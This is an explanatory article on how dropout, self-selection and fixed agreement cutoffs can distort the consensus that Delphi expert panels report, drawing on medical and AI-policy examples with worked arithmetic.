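# How dropout, agreement cutoffs and self-selection distort expert panels on AI

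## What is a Delphi panel, and how does it arrive at a consensus?

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who anonymously answer the same questionnaire several times and see a summary of the group's answers before each repetition. At the end, the organisers count how many panellists agree on each item and publish the items with enough agreement. The method is a form of structured expert judgement, in which researchers follow fixed rules for collecting and combining experts' estimates or ratings. Medical societies, governments and AI researchers use these techniques when the data needed to answer a question do not exist.

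Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, explained why it makes sense to ask experts in that situation. Governments plan weapons, schools and cities ten to fifty years ahead whether or not any theory can predict that far, so somebody's intuition already guides the plans. Gordon and Helmer thought it better to collect intuition systematically from recognised experts than to rely on casual guesses, but they did not claim that the resulting forecasts were reliable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly put 24 AI risks to a Delphi panel because data on many of the risks are scarce and the field changes quickly.

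In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) advise against a Delphi study when the evidence is already strong or when the question calls for a large, representative sample. Organisers hand-pick the panel, which is usually small, so its result describes the views of its members. Claiming that experts in general share those views needs a separate argument.

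### How a study runs

No single authority sets the procedure for a Delphi study. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, an early handbook, considered designing one closer to an art than a science. Usually, though, a small team writes the questionnaire and summarises the replies, and a larger group of experts answers the questions.

The team first recruits experts, rarely at random. It searches the literature for authors, asks colleagues and professional societies for nominations, and often asks the experts it has already approached to suggest others. Each invited person then decides whether to take part. Because of this self-selection, those who accept may differ from those who decline or don't reply.

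Some studies open with a preliminary questionnaire in which panellists propose the issues themselves. In the first rating round, everyone answers closed questions, for instance by scoring a statement from 1 to 9, giving a probability, or naming a year, and usually adds reasons. The team then compiles feedback, a summary of the group's answers and reasons that panellists read before answering again. It typically contains the median or mean, a measure of how widely the answers spread, and the comments with names removed. Many teams also show panellists their own earlier answers next to the group's. Panellists then keep or revise their answers. Each pass of the questionnaire is a round, and most studies have two or three, each lasting one to eight weeks.

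Delphi panels keep answers anonymous so that rank doesn't influence the result. Nobody knows which answer came from the most famous panelist, and anyone can change their mind without losing face. Early RAND practice still asked more of outliers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described inviting everyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend it or reconsider it.

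The rounds end when the answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or when the team has run the number of rounds it planned. Answers are stable when they change little from one round to the next, so a panel that splits evenly in the same way in two consecutive rounds has stable answers but no consensus. To judge consensus, the team must also choose a consensus threshold, the level of agreement at which it counts an item as agreed. Khodyakov and colleagues give the example of requiring 75% of responses to be above 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. Other studies use different figures.

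In Gordon and Helmer's study, for example, a panel on scientific breakthroughs proposed 49 developments, including the chemical control of hereditary defects. Each panellist spread probabilities for each development over a series of future periods, and the researchers used these to work out the year by which that panellist gave it an even chance of happening. For hereditary defects, the median year was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. The researchers told the panel that it agreed on whether this would happen but disagreed on when, and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain their answers. In the next round, the median moved to 2000 and the middle half narrowed to 1989–2015.

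They then passed on an argument from the minority who expected a much later date or none at all. These panelists argued that treatment would have to reach the embryo, so scientists would first have to learn to grow embryos outside the womb. The median stayed at 2000, and the middle half of the estimates narrowed again, to 1990–2010. Gordon and Helmer accepted this as a reasonably narrow consensus. "Consensus" here meant a tight spread of dates, and they judged when it was tight enough. They had also sharpened the wording of the item along the way, and could only guess how much of the narrowing came from that.

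### From forecasts to recommendations

The Delphi method began in 1948, when the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, started a project to help the United States Air Force forecast how technology would affect warfare. RAND first called it the "Prediction Study" and later Project Delphi. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. RAND kept the report secret for ten years.

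Dalkey and Helmer (1963) introduced the method to the public in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describing its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. A year later, Gordon and Helmer's study used six panels to forecast subjects from population growth to space travel. By the last round, the automation panel's median forecast for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990.

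Forecasts like these can eventually be checked against what happens, but much of what Delphi panels produce today cannot. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, found 19,831 journal articles on the method, only 12 of them from the 1960s and almost 10,000 from the 2010s. Social scientists were the main users at first, but medicine became the main field from the 1980s, and medical journals account for 65% of the total.

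Medical researchers mostly wanted to decide which procedures were appropriate for which patients when clinical trials gave no answer, rather than make predictions, and RAND researchers adapted Delphi for this purpose. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, 9 to 18 specialists read a review of the evidence, rate how appropriate each use of a treatment is from 1 to 9, meet to discuss their disagreements, and rate again. Researchers now use Delphi panels to write clinical guidelines, choose the outcomes that trials should measure, and decide what medical students should learn.

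Agreement serves a different purpose in a forecast than in a recommendation. If a panel agrees that a machine will pass a test by 1990, the agreement is a means to a good forecast, which is wrong if no machine passes by then. If a panel agrees that doctors should offer a treatment, the agreement is itself the main support for the recommendation. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, warn that a false consensus then carries unearned authority. Panels on AI make both forecasts and recommendations, sometimes in the same questionnaire, as when they estimate the probability of a harm and rate who ought to prevent it.

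Some Delphi studies do not aim for agreement. Organisers of a policy Delphi recruit people with opposed views to map where they differ and which options they could all accept. The distortions that concern a reader of "expert consensus" arise mainly in ordinary Delphi studies, which do seek agreement.

### Surveys, tournaments and small panels

AI researchers also use three other kinds of exercise, and press reports tend to describe the results of all four as what experts think.

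A one-time survey questions a group of people once, without giving them feedback or a chance to revise their answers. According to Nasa and colleagues, a survey measures existing opinion, whereas the organisers of a Delphi study design its questionnaire to generate agreement. Because a survey has only one round, respondents can't drop out between rounds or move their answers closer to the group's. Self-selection remains a problem, and it can be severe in a large email survey. The best-known estimates of when AI will outperform people at most tasks come from one-time surveys.

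In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events, and the organisers score them. A common score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and the lowest average wins. The scoring rewards accuracy and gives no credit for agreement. It also requires questions that are settled within a reasonable time. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, a forecast that no one can score soon.

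In a small elicitation panel, perhaps five to twenty specialists each give a probability or a range of values, often in an interview with a trained facilitator. The organisers then combine the answers by a formula. Suppose three specialists put the chance of some accident at 1%, 5% and 30%. The plain average is 12% and the median is 5%. Some organisers instead give more weight to specialists who did well on test questions with known answers. The specialists don't have to agree, so the panel needs no consensus threshold. But the choice of formula can change the result a lot, and with so few people, so can the choice of whom to invite.

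These methods overlap. Some tournaments let participants read each other's arguments, and some Delphi studies ask for probabilities and report the panel's average. For any of these exercises, a reader needs to know whether participants saw each other's answers, whether any left before the end, and what rule was used to combine the answers.

### One panel, from 800 invitations to 152 completers

In a hypothetical Delphi study on AI policy, the organisers invite 800 experts and 200 answer the first round. One item is the statement "Developers should let outside evaluators test their most capable models before release." In the first round, 138 people (69%) agree, so the item falls short of the organisers' 75% threshold for consensus. The organisers send out feedback and run two more rounds. In the last round, 152 people remain and 117 of them (77%) agree, so the item is published as a point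 of expert consensus.

The 77% figure could partly reflect who chose to take part. Three-quarters of the invited experts never answered. If people who favour regulation were keener to fill in a questionnaire about it, the panel was lopsided before the first round began. If the 600 who didn't answer had been evenly divided on the item, agreement among all 800 would have been 55%, not 69%. Statisticians call this error non-response bias, and the organisers cannot detect it from their own data, which contains no answers from the people who didn't respond.

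The rise in agreement could also be partly due to who left. The study lost 48 of its 200 panellists between the first round and the last. This loss is called attrition. The retention rate, the share of first-round panellists who complete the last round, was 76% (152 of 200). That is respectable for a Delphi panel, since Khodyakov and colleagues note that losing half the panel or more is not rare. But suppose that 27 of the 48 were dissenters, meaning panellists whose answer lay outside the majority's on this item, and 21 had agreed with the majority. Removing them from the first-round totals leaves 117 people who agree and 35 who do not, so agreement rises from 69% to 77% without anyone changing their mind.

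The result also depends on the agreement threshold. The item passes at 75% with three votes to spare, but at 80% it would have needed 122 votes and failed, and the same answers would have been reported as a lack of consensus.

A fourth possibility is that some of the panellists who stayed changed their answers. Suppose the 48 left for reasons that had little to do with the item, so that 32 of them had agreed with it and 16 had not. Of the 152 completers, the panellists who answer every round, 106 agreed at the start. If 11 dissenters among them switch after reading the feedback, the final count is again 117 out of 152. The majority's reasons may have persuaded them, as the method's inventors hoped. Or they may have tired of justifying themselves and given way to get the study finished, which methodologists call forced consensus. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their procedure spared experts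 the pressure of a face-to-face meeting but still exerted a "milder form of anonymous social pressure".

The published percentage is the same in each of these cases. To tell whether panellists left or changed their minds, the organisers have to follow individuals from round to round, as Gordon and Helmer did for their panel on war. That panel's estimates of the chance of a major war fell between June 1963 and January 1964, while its membership was changing. Among the people who had answered both questionnaires, the researchers found that none had raised their estimate for the next ten years, so turnover alone could not explain the fall. The comparison could not show whether those people had responded to seven months of news or to one another.

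## Do the experts who disagree drop out?

Methodologists who write about Delphi studies often warn that panellists in the minority leave early, so that the last round shows more agreement than the panel began with. In the hypothetical AI panel of 200 people, departures alone could have lifted agreement on an item from 69% to 77%. The explanation is plausible, since a panellist who learns from the feedback that most colleagues disagree may find it easier to ignore the next email than to defend an unpopular answer again. Few researchers have checked whether this happens often enough to distort results.

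### Where the claim comes from

Citations in several later papers lead back to an article about clinical trials, *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*. In it, Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011) reviewed 15 studies that had used the Delphi method to draw up core outcome sets, short lists of the results that every trial on a given disease should measure. They wrote that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out", and that attrition could therefore make a panel look more united than it was. They cited no study for this, and the 15 studies contained little data to test it. Only 11 reported what share of first-round respondents completed the final round, and none published the results of every round for every outcome.

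Sinha and colleagues also drafted a paragraph for organisers to send to panellists, explaining that the results would overstate agreement if people left because they felt outnumbered. In *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities*, the organisers of a panel on elder abuse describe the risk in almost the same words, but judge it to be fairly low because 81% of their panellists stayed between rounds. This is limited reassurance, since those who left could still have been mostly dissenters.

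Most later writers also present the effect only as a possibility, including *The COMET Handbook*, a 2017 manual for developing core outcome sets, and Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019) in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a 2025 review, quotes Gargon and colleagues for the claim but notes that the reasons for dropping out remain unclear and have been studied too little. *Toward an Occupational Justice–Informed Vocational Rehabilitation Framework* (2026), which reports on a panel in Namibia that shrank from 11 people to eight, cautions that the range of views may have narrowed if the three who withdrew thought differently.

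In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues state without hedging that dissenters are more likely to leave when attrition is high. They cite a 2019 article by Humphrey-Murto and de Wit, "The Delphi method-more research please".

### What leavers had answered

Testing whether dissenting experts drop out more often means comparing the first-round answers of panellists who left with those of panellists who stayed. Michael Bardecki reported in 1984 that panellists with extreme views dropped out more often than those near the group's average. In a 1999 review of experiments on Delphi, Gene Rowe and George Wright noted that he had not fully described the study. His report therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives no usable estimate of its size.

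According to *The COMET Handbook*, by 2017 only one project on core outcomes had checked whether the people who dropped out had scored differently from those who stayed. Harman and colleagues (2015) plotted participants' average first-round scores separately for the two groups. If the leavers' averages fall well inside the range of the stayers', attrition has probably done little damage. If they cluster at the low end, the remaining scores will make the outcomes look more important than the full panel thought they were. But Harman's panel had too few leavers to show much either way. Gargon and colleagues count 85 responses from the 99 people invited to its second round, which leaves 14 leavers across six professional groups.

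Averages can also hide disagreement. Someone who scores survival at 9 and pain at 3 has the same average as someone who scores them the other way round. The handbook therefore also suggests comparing leavers and stayers on each outcome, but warns that running many such tests will produce some differences by chance.

Webbe, Duffy and colleagues (2019), in *Core outcomes in neonatology*, asked parents, former patients, nurses, doctors and researchers to rate 104 outcomes of newborn care from 1 to 9. Of the 414 people who started, 173 completed all three rounds. The team compared the first-round scores of people who took part only in that round with the scores of people who took part throughout. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found differences on 19 outcomes. For two of these, the difference affected whether the outcome met the team's definition of "core", and the team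 took both to a final meeting for discussion.

The leavers held different views on almost one outcome in five, and this changed the classification of about one outcome in fifty. But most of them probably left for reasons other than finding themselves outnumbered. Webbe and colleagues first showed participants the group's scores in the second questionnaire, which 223 people opened. The other 191 had left before they saw how anyone else had answered, and they make up about four-fifths of everyone who did not finish.

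Parents and former patients left most often. Of the 244 who started, 53 finished, compared with 59 of 83 doctors. They also disagreed more with the doctors than researchers did. Their average scores correlated with the doctors' at only 0.51, while the researchers' correlated with the doctors' at 0.96. Webbe and colleagues suggest that caring commitments may explain the losses. Parents and former patients were the largest group at the start, so it would be odd to call them a minority that gave up. The panel lost much of one point of view, probably for reasons that had little to do with that view.

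Smaller comparisons give mixed results. For *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, 74 people rated standards of care in the first round and 38 returned for the second. The researchers found no significant difference between the first-round ratings of those who returned and the 36 who didn't. However, they used a significance level of 0.001 to allow for multiple comparisons. With groups this small, a test that strict reliably detects only large gaps, of about one standard deviation or more, so they could easily have missed a real but moderate difference.

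By contrast, a study of midwives hints that discontented experts drop out. In *Development and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification for a Salutogenic Approach*, the 12 midwives who left after the first round had a lower opinion of the quality of care than those who stayed, with an average of 2.25 against 2.79 (p = 0.010). But the score came from a background question, not from the ratings of the 166 interventions the panel was assessing. The team also compared several characteristics, so this difference could be due to chance.

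More teams now plan to check whether the experts who drop out disagreed with those who stayed. *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)*, a panel protocol, describes numbering participants so that the organisers could make this comparison. For *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, a reporting guideline for genetic studies of drug response, the researchers plotted average scores as Harman had done and judged by eye the risk that dropout had biased the results.

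Even a clear difference in answers would not prove that disagreement makes people drop out. Testing that would take an experiment that randomly showed some panellists a majority against them and others a majority on their side, then counted who came back. Belton and colleagues had 252 people, recruited online, answer ten yes-or-no forecasting questions and then read between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, always two to one against the participant's own view. Participants found the workload moderate, even in the largest groups. But no one saw a majority on their own side, so there was no comparison group. The researchers were also measuring workload and satisfaction, and participants could revise each answer straight away, so they did not have weeks of waiting in which to lose interest.

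### Comparisons by job, age and region

Many organisers compare the backgrounds of experts who leave and experts who stay, but not their answers. For *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use*, Onwuharine, Clark and colleagues (2026) asked British radiologists when a prostate scan needs an injected contrast agent and when the scan should cover the whole body. Twenty-one answered the first round, 14 the second and 11 the third. The team compared the 14 who continued to the second round with the seven who left on seniority, specialty, experience, region and how often they read prostate scans. All seven who left were consultants, compared with 71% of those who continued, and five of the seven read prostate scans daily, compared with half of those who continued. The team saw no consistent pattern and concluded that dropout had probably not changed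 the panel's make-up much.

These details are useful, but two consultants with the same experience in the same region can disagree about contrast agents, and the team ran the study because practice varied. The team could link people between the first two rounds, so it could have compared their answers too. It anonymised the later rounds, so it could not do this for the three people who left after the second.

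Those three could have changed the result on one item. In the last round, 8 of the 11 remaining radiologists (73%) supported a whole-body scan for cancer that has just grown through the edge of the prostate, with no other warning sign. The team's threshold for consensus was 70%, and a slightly broader version of the question had missed it in the second round. If the three had stayed, support would have been 57% (8 of 14) if they all opposed the scan and 79% if they all supported it.

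As in the neonatal study, disagreement with the group is unlikely to explain the earlier losses. Six of the seven radiologists who left at that point had declined further questionnaires while filling in the first one, before the team had any feedback to send.

Other recent panels have the same gap. In a study of how stigmatising various psychiatric labels are, 26 of the 48 participants finished. *Perceptions of mental health stigma toward diagnostic labels* (2026) reports that those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed in sex, age or education. The panel reached consensus on 20 of 61 labels and judged nearly all of those 20 highly stigmatising. If people who found the labels harmless were more likely to leave, comparing sex, age and education would not reveal it. A panel on technology for responding to drug overdoses fell from 23 members to 14, and *Defining terminology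 and outcome measures for evaluating overdose response technology* (2025) breaks down the losses by age, gender, ethnicity and education.

### An experiment with invitations

One randomised experiment comes close to answering the question. Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021), in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, ran it within a real survey on which aspects of axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, trials should measure. They invited 188 patients and 188 experts and randomly divided them into two groups. In one group, of 187, only people who had answered a round received the next questionnaire. In the other, of 189, everyone received every questionnaire. The participants did not know about the experiment.

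Organisers commonly exclude experts who miss a round from all later rounds. If dissenters are the ones who skip a round, a group run this way should end up with more false agreement than one whose members can return.

In the third round, 86 people in the first group answered (46% of those originally invited), compared with 116 in the second (61%). The two groups nevertheless selected the same aspects of the disease, with one exception. Complications outside the muscles and skeleton reached the 70% threshold only in the group that was always invited, where 73% rated them critical, compared with 61% in the other group. Boel and colleagues concluded that the invitation rule does not seem to affect the outcome, but recommended inviting everyone to every round because the result then better represents the original panel.

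The always-invited group's higher response came from people who had missed earlier rounds. The counts that Boel and colleagues give for people who missed at least one round imply that only 75 members of this group answered all three, fewer than the 86 in the other group. Another 41 answered the last questionnaire after skipping at least one earlier round, and 16 of them had skipped both. Repeated invitations brought people back, but they also brought in people who gave their first answer after seeing the group's opinion.

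This does not show that dissenters stay, because Boel and colleagues never compared the first-round ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed. If dissenters ignored every later email, both groups would have lost them equally and reached the same inflated agreement. A small effect would also have been hard to see, because six of the 12 aspects had at least 80% support in both groups, and a modest difference between the groups could not have moved these across a 70% cutoff. The one aspect that did fall on different sides of the cutoff was close to it, and with groups of this size its 12-point gap could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that the choice between the two rules seldom matters much when agreement is high to begin with, but it included few contested items, so it is weaker evidence for divided panels.

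### Other reasons for leaving

People drop out of long questionnaires whatever their opinions. Gargon and colleagues looked at 72 panels in 31 Delphi studies on core outcomes and recorded what share of the people invited to the second round of rating took part. The share ranged from 45% to 100% and was usually 80% or more. The expected share fell by 1.4 percentage points for every ten extra items, so it would be about 11 points lower for a study with 100 items than for one with 20. Larger panels also lost proportionally more people, about four points for every 50 additional members.

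They found no significant link with the number of rounds, but they analysed only the second round of rating, so they could not see the effect of a third or fourth. No one assigned questionnaires to panels at random, so studies with long lists may differ in other ways from studies with short ones. Question order can also matter. Gargon and colleagues describe an earlier randomised experiment in which health professionals seemed less motivated to respond when the clinical questions came first.

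When organisers know why people left, they mostly cite lack of time. *What should we know about dementia in the 21st Century?* reports that its panel fell from 19 members to 15, and that the reasons for refusing or leaving included time commitments and periods of leave. In *An Exploration of Factors Related to Dissemination*, a study of how to spread online health programmes, three people resigned from the last round for lack of time and two had left no contact details. The researchers did not know why most of the others had left. *The COMET Handbook* also lists holidays, long gaps between rounds, and staff changing jobs.

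These explanations may not be accurate. "No time" is a polite thing to write to a colleague, and a person whose views the group keeps rejecting may well describe the feeling as lack of interest. More importantly, dropout can distort the results even when people leave for innocent reasons. Suppose that on an AI panel the engineers at companies are busier than the academics and leave more often, and that they are also more sceptical of regulation. Agreement on regulation then rises just as it would if they had left in protest. Knowing why people leave matters for keeping panellists, but dropout changes the published percentage only if those who agree and those who disagree leave at different rates.

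### The arithmetic of unequal retention

The size of the effect follows from three numbers. Let *p* be the share of first-round panellists who agree with a statement, *a* the share of those agreers who stay to the end, and *d* the share of dissenters who stay. If nobody changes an answer (panellists do, for reasons that need separate treatment), the final share in agreement is

final share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

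The top line counts the agreers who remain, and the bottom line counts everyone who remains.

If 140 of 200 panellists agree with an item, agreement is 70% and the item falls short of a 75% threshold. If 119 of the 140 agreers (*a* = 85%) and 33 of the 60 dissenters (*d* = 55%) then stay for the last round, 119 of the remaining 152 agree, which is 78%, so the item passes.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The panel began with 140 agreers and 60 dissenters, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. Unequal retention multiplies these odds by *a*/*d*, here 85/55 or about 1.55, which gives 3.6 to 1, or 78% agreement again. Only the ratio of the two retention rates matters, so if they are equal, the final share is *p* however many people leave. Had the panel kept 30% of each side, 42 agreers and 18 dissenters would have remained, and agreement would still be 70%.

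When experts who agree and experts who disagree drop out at equal rates, the level of agreement stays the same on average, but it can still shift in a single panel. If 60 of those 200 people stay purely by luck, agreement among them will typically be within about five points of 70%. Heavy dropout therefore makes a result noisier even when it introduces no bias, and an item near the cutoff can pass or fail by chance.

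Even when attrition is low, dissenters can leave at a higher rate than agreers and so raise the final level of agreement. Suppose a panel keeps 81% of its members, like the one on elder abuse, and begins with 70% agreement on an item. If 87% of agreers and 67% of dissenters stay, and nobody changes their answer, overall retention is 81% and final agreement is just over 75%. An organiser can't tell from the overall rate alone whether both sides stayed at the same rate.

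The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In the neonatal study, 111 parents and former patients completed the first round and 53 the last, while the number of doctors fell from 74 to 59. If every parent and former patient had wanted an outcome and every doctor had rejected it, support across the two groups combined would have fallen from 60% to 47% through dropout alone. Webbe and colleagues avoided this by requiring 70% support within each group, so a group kept its influence even if it shrank.

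It also follows that *a* and *d* are properties of an item, not of a person. An expert who sides with the majority on forty statements and against it on five removes forty agreements and five dissents by leaving. For attrition to inflate consensus across a whole questionnaire, the people who leave would have to be dissenters on most of it. The 19 outcomes out of 104 in the neonatal study suggest that attrition affects a few items and leaves most unchanged.

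Whether dropout could push an item to the 75% agreement cutoff depends mainly on what share of the panel agreed with it at the start. The table assumes that 90% of those who agreed stay, and gives the percentage of dissenters staying at which the item just reaches 75%.

| Agreement in the first round | Retention among dissenters that brings it to 75% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 70% |
| 65% | 56% |
| 60% | 45% |
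| 50% | 30% |

An item that starts at 70% agreement can reach the agreement cutoff with only a moderate gap between the dropout rates of dissenters and agreers, one that ordinary differences in workload could produce. For an evenly split item to reach it, seven in ten dissenters would have to leave while nine in ten agreers stayed, and organisers would probably notice that.

Organisers who keep an identifier for each panellist can calculate *a* and *d* for every item from answers they already hold. Without identifiers, as in the last round of the radiology study, nobody can calculate these rates, and a reader can only work out how far the missing answers might have changed the total.

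## Does a fixed agreement cutoff create consensus?

Even when no expert drops out, whether a panel reports consensus can depend on the agreement cutoff its organisers chose. On a panel about preventing second strokes, all the experts answered both rounds and joined the final meeting. The organisers counted a statement as agreed if at least 75% of the experts, meaning ten or more, accepted both the statement and the evidence for it. At 80%, a statement with exactly ten supporters would have failed. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* justifies the 75% cutoff by citing a review of 100 Delphi studies in which that was the median.

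Panel size, the number of votes and the labels on the rating scale can also affect whether an item near the cutoff passes.

### Where the cutoffs come from

The stroke panel based its choice on *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014), a review of 100 randomly sampled Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The organisers of 86 studies concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but they had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of those studies. In the other 44, the published method left them free to decide what counted as consensus after seeing the answers.

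*Signs and symptoms of disordered eating in pregnancy* reports that the cutoffs in that sample ranged from 50% to 97%. Its organisers also adopted 75% because it was the median. Diamond and colleagues had described what researchers did, and later researchers treated the description as a standard. The median of earlier choices doesn't show that 75% separates real agreement from apparent agreement better than 70% or 80% would.

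In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Julia Schifano and Marlen Niederberger report a similar spread across 287 health studies published between 2018 and 2021, with cutoffs ranging from 40% to 100% and, again, a median of 75%. More studies used 70% (87 studies) or 80% (67) than 75% (49). Only 36% of the studies reported defining consensus in advance, while 3% reported defining it afterwards and 61% did not report when they defined it. These are the better-documented studies, since the reviewers had already excluded others whose criterion for consensus was unclear.

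The labels for levels of agreement also vary. Schifano and Niederberger mention two grading schemes that researchers could adopt as a common standard. Under one, 70% agreement is "high" consensus. The other requires 75% for "consensus" and classes anything from 50% up to that point as majority agreement. An item with 72% agreement would therefore be high consensus under the first scheme but only majority agreement under the second.

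### One set of answers, nine rules

To see how much the choice of rule matters, Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, applied nine definitions of consensus from published studies to the last-round answers of two child health panels. One was the neonatal panel whose dropouts they had studied earlier. The other dealt with gastroschisis, a condition in which a baby is born with its intestines outside the body. Both panels rated the importance of outcomes from 1 to 9. Seven of the nine definitions appear below, with the number of outcomes that passed each.

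| Rule | Gastroschisis (87 outcomes) | Newborn care (114 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of participants rate it above 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Over 70% of each group rate it 7–9, under 15% of each group rate it 1–3 | 18 | 15 |
| Over 75% of participants rate it 7–9 | 25 | 21 |
| Over 70% of participants rate it 7–9, under 15% rate it 1–3 | 27 | 24 |
| Over 60% of three groups out of four rate it 7–9 | 33 | 29 |
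| The median in every group is between 7 and 9 | 39 | 44 |
| Over 80% of participants rate it 6–9 | 39 | 44 |

Going from the strictest rule to the loosest changes the status of at least 39 of the 114 newborn outcomes and at least 32 of the 87 gastroschisis outcomes. Small differences in wording also matter. The second and fourth rows use the same percentages, but one applies them to each group separately and the other to everyone together. Nine outcomes in each panel passed the combined version but failed the separate one.

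Webbe and colleagues ranked the panels' outcomes in three ways, by mean score, by median score, and by the share of people who gave a high score. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.9 or above. The participants' answers therefore support the claim that one outcome matters more than another much better than they support the claim that 24 outcomes are agreed and the other 90 are not.

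None of the nine rules performed best for both panels. Webbe and colleagues compared each rule's list with the outcomes that the projects adopted after a face-to-face meeting, 8 for gastroschisis and 12 for newborn care. They scored each rule by Youden's index, the share of adopted outcomes that the rule picks out minus the share of rejected outcomes that it includes. A perfect rule scores 1 and a random one 0. Scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.92. The comparison favors the rules that the projects had used, because those rules shaped what people saw at the meetings.

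### How chance moves an item across the line

Suppose that 70% of all the experts in a field agree with a statement, and an organiser recruits 20 of them at random. The statement reaches 75% if at least 15 of the 20 agree. The probability of exactly *k* agreements is

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 20. Adding this up for *k* from 15 to 20 gives 42%. So a statement that falls short of the cutoff among experts as a whole passes on more than two panels in five. With 200 panellists, at least 150 have to agree, and the probability falls to about 7%.

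| Agreement among all experts | Passes 75% on a panel of 20 | Panel of 50 | Panel of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 22% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 97% |

A statement with enough support among experts to pass can also fail by chance. On a panel of 20, a statement backed by 80% of experts misses the cutoff one time in five.

The published list makes the errors harder to see. If a questionnaire contains 40 statements, each backed by 70% of experts, a panel of 20 with a 75% cutoff will pass about 17 of them. Average panel agreement on those 17 will be about 80%, because the statements that pass are those whose supporters happened to be overrepresented on the panel. A reader who sees only the list will overestimate support for these statements by about ten points on average.

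In a small panel, one person's vote can decide whether an item reaches the cutoff. A panel on hospital nutrition in Guatemala required 70% agreement, which *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* translates into 12 of 16 people in the first round, 8 of 11 in the second and 9 of 12 in the third. One vote was worth between six and nine percentage points. In the second round, no item could score between 64% (seven votes) and 73% (eight), so a 65% cutoff would have produced the same results as 70%.

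Some organisers raise the agreement cutoff when the panel is small. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study, used 85% for this reason, to make the result robust. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false agreements but misses more real ones. On a panel of 20, the 85% cutoff lowers the chance that a statement supported by 70% of experts passes from 42% to 11%, but it also lowers the chance for a statement supported by 80% of experts from 80% to 41%.

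These calculations treat the panel as a random sample, which Delphi panels rarely are. Experts who nominate one another may well think alike, in which case 20 of their answers provide less information than answers from 20 people drawn at random. Even if a result describes only the 20 panellists, chance still affects it because the same person may answer the same question differently on another day.

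Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked patients waiting for a knee replacement at five German hospitals to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, then asked them again two days to two weeks later. The 87 patients who answered both times saw no feedback in between. On a five-point scale with a 75% cutoff, three of the 19 goals changed status. The share calling "walking stairs" very important rose from 74.7% to 77.0%, and the share for general health rose from 73.6% to 79.3%, so both reached consensus only the second time. Durability of the implant fell from 75.9% to 73.6% and lost it. One goal changed status on a three-point scale, and none did on a nine-point scale. Experts rating statements in their own field may be steadier than these patients, but here a shift of about two percentage points was enough to create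 or remove a consensus.

### Only the failures get another vote

Many organisers stop asking about an item once it passes the cutoff and ask again about the ones that fail. *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy* planned from the start to reword and re-vote on any statement that missed the threshold. *How to develop young physical activity leaders?* removed items from later questionnaires once more than 75% of panellists agreed. After two rounds, it dropped items below 65% agreement, took those between 65% and 75% to a discussion group, revised them and asked again.

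When organisers ask again only about items that failed, random changes of opinion can add items to the consensus but never remove them. Suppose 14 of 20 panellists support a statement, one vote short of a 75% cutoff, and between rounds each supporter has a 7.5% chance of changing sides and each dissenter a 17.5% chance. On average, about one person moves in each direction, so there is no trend in the panel's opinion, but the statement still has about a 35% chance of reaching the cutoff in the next round. A statement that starts with 15 supporters, with the same average movement of one person each way, has about a 34% chance of falling below the cutoff. These errors roughly cancel out if the organisers ask about both statements again, but they all add to the consensus if the organisers ask only about the one that failed.

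If ten statements get 14 votes and ten get 15, the first vote yields ten agreed statements. If the panel voted again on all twenty, the expected number of agreed statements would still be about ten. If it voted again only on the ten that failed, the total would rise to 13 or 14, even though the panel's opinion had not changed. A third vote on the remaining failures would add more.

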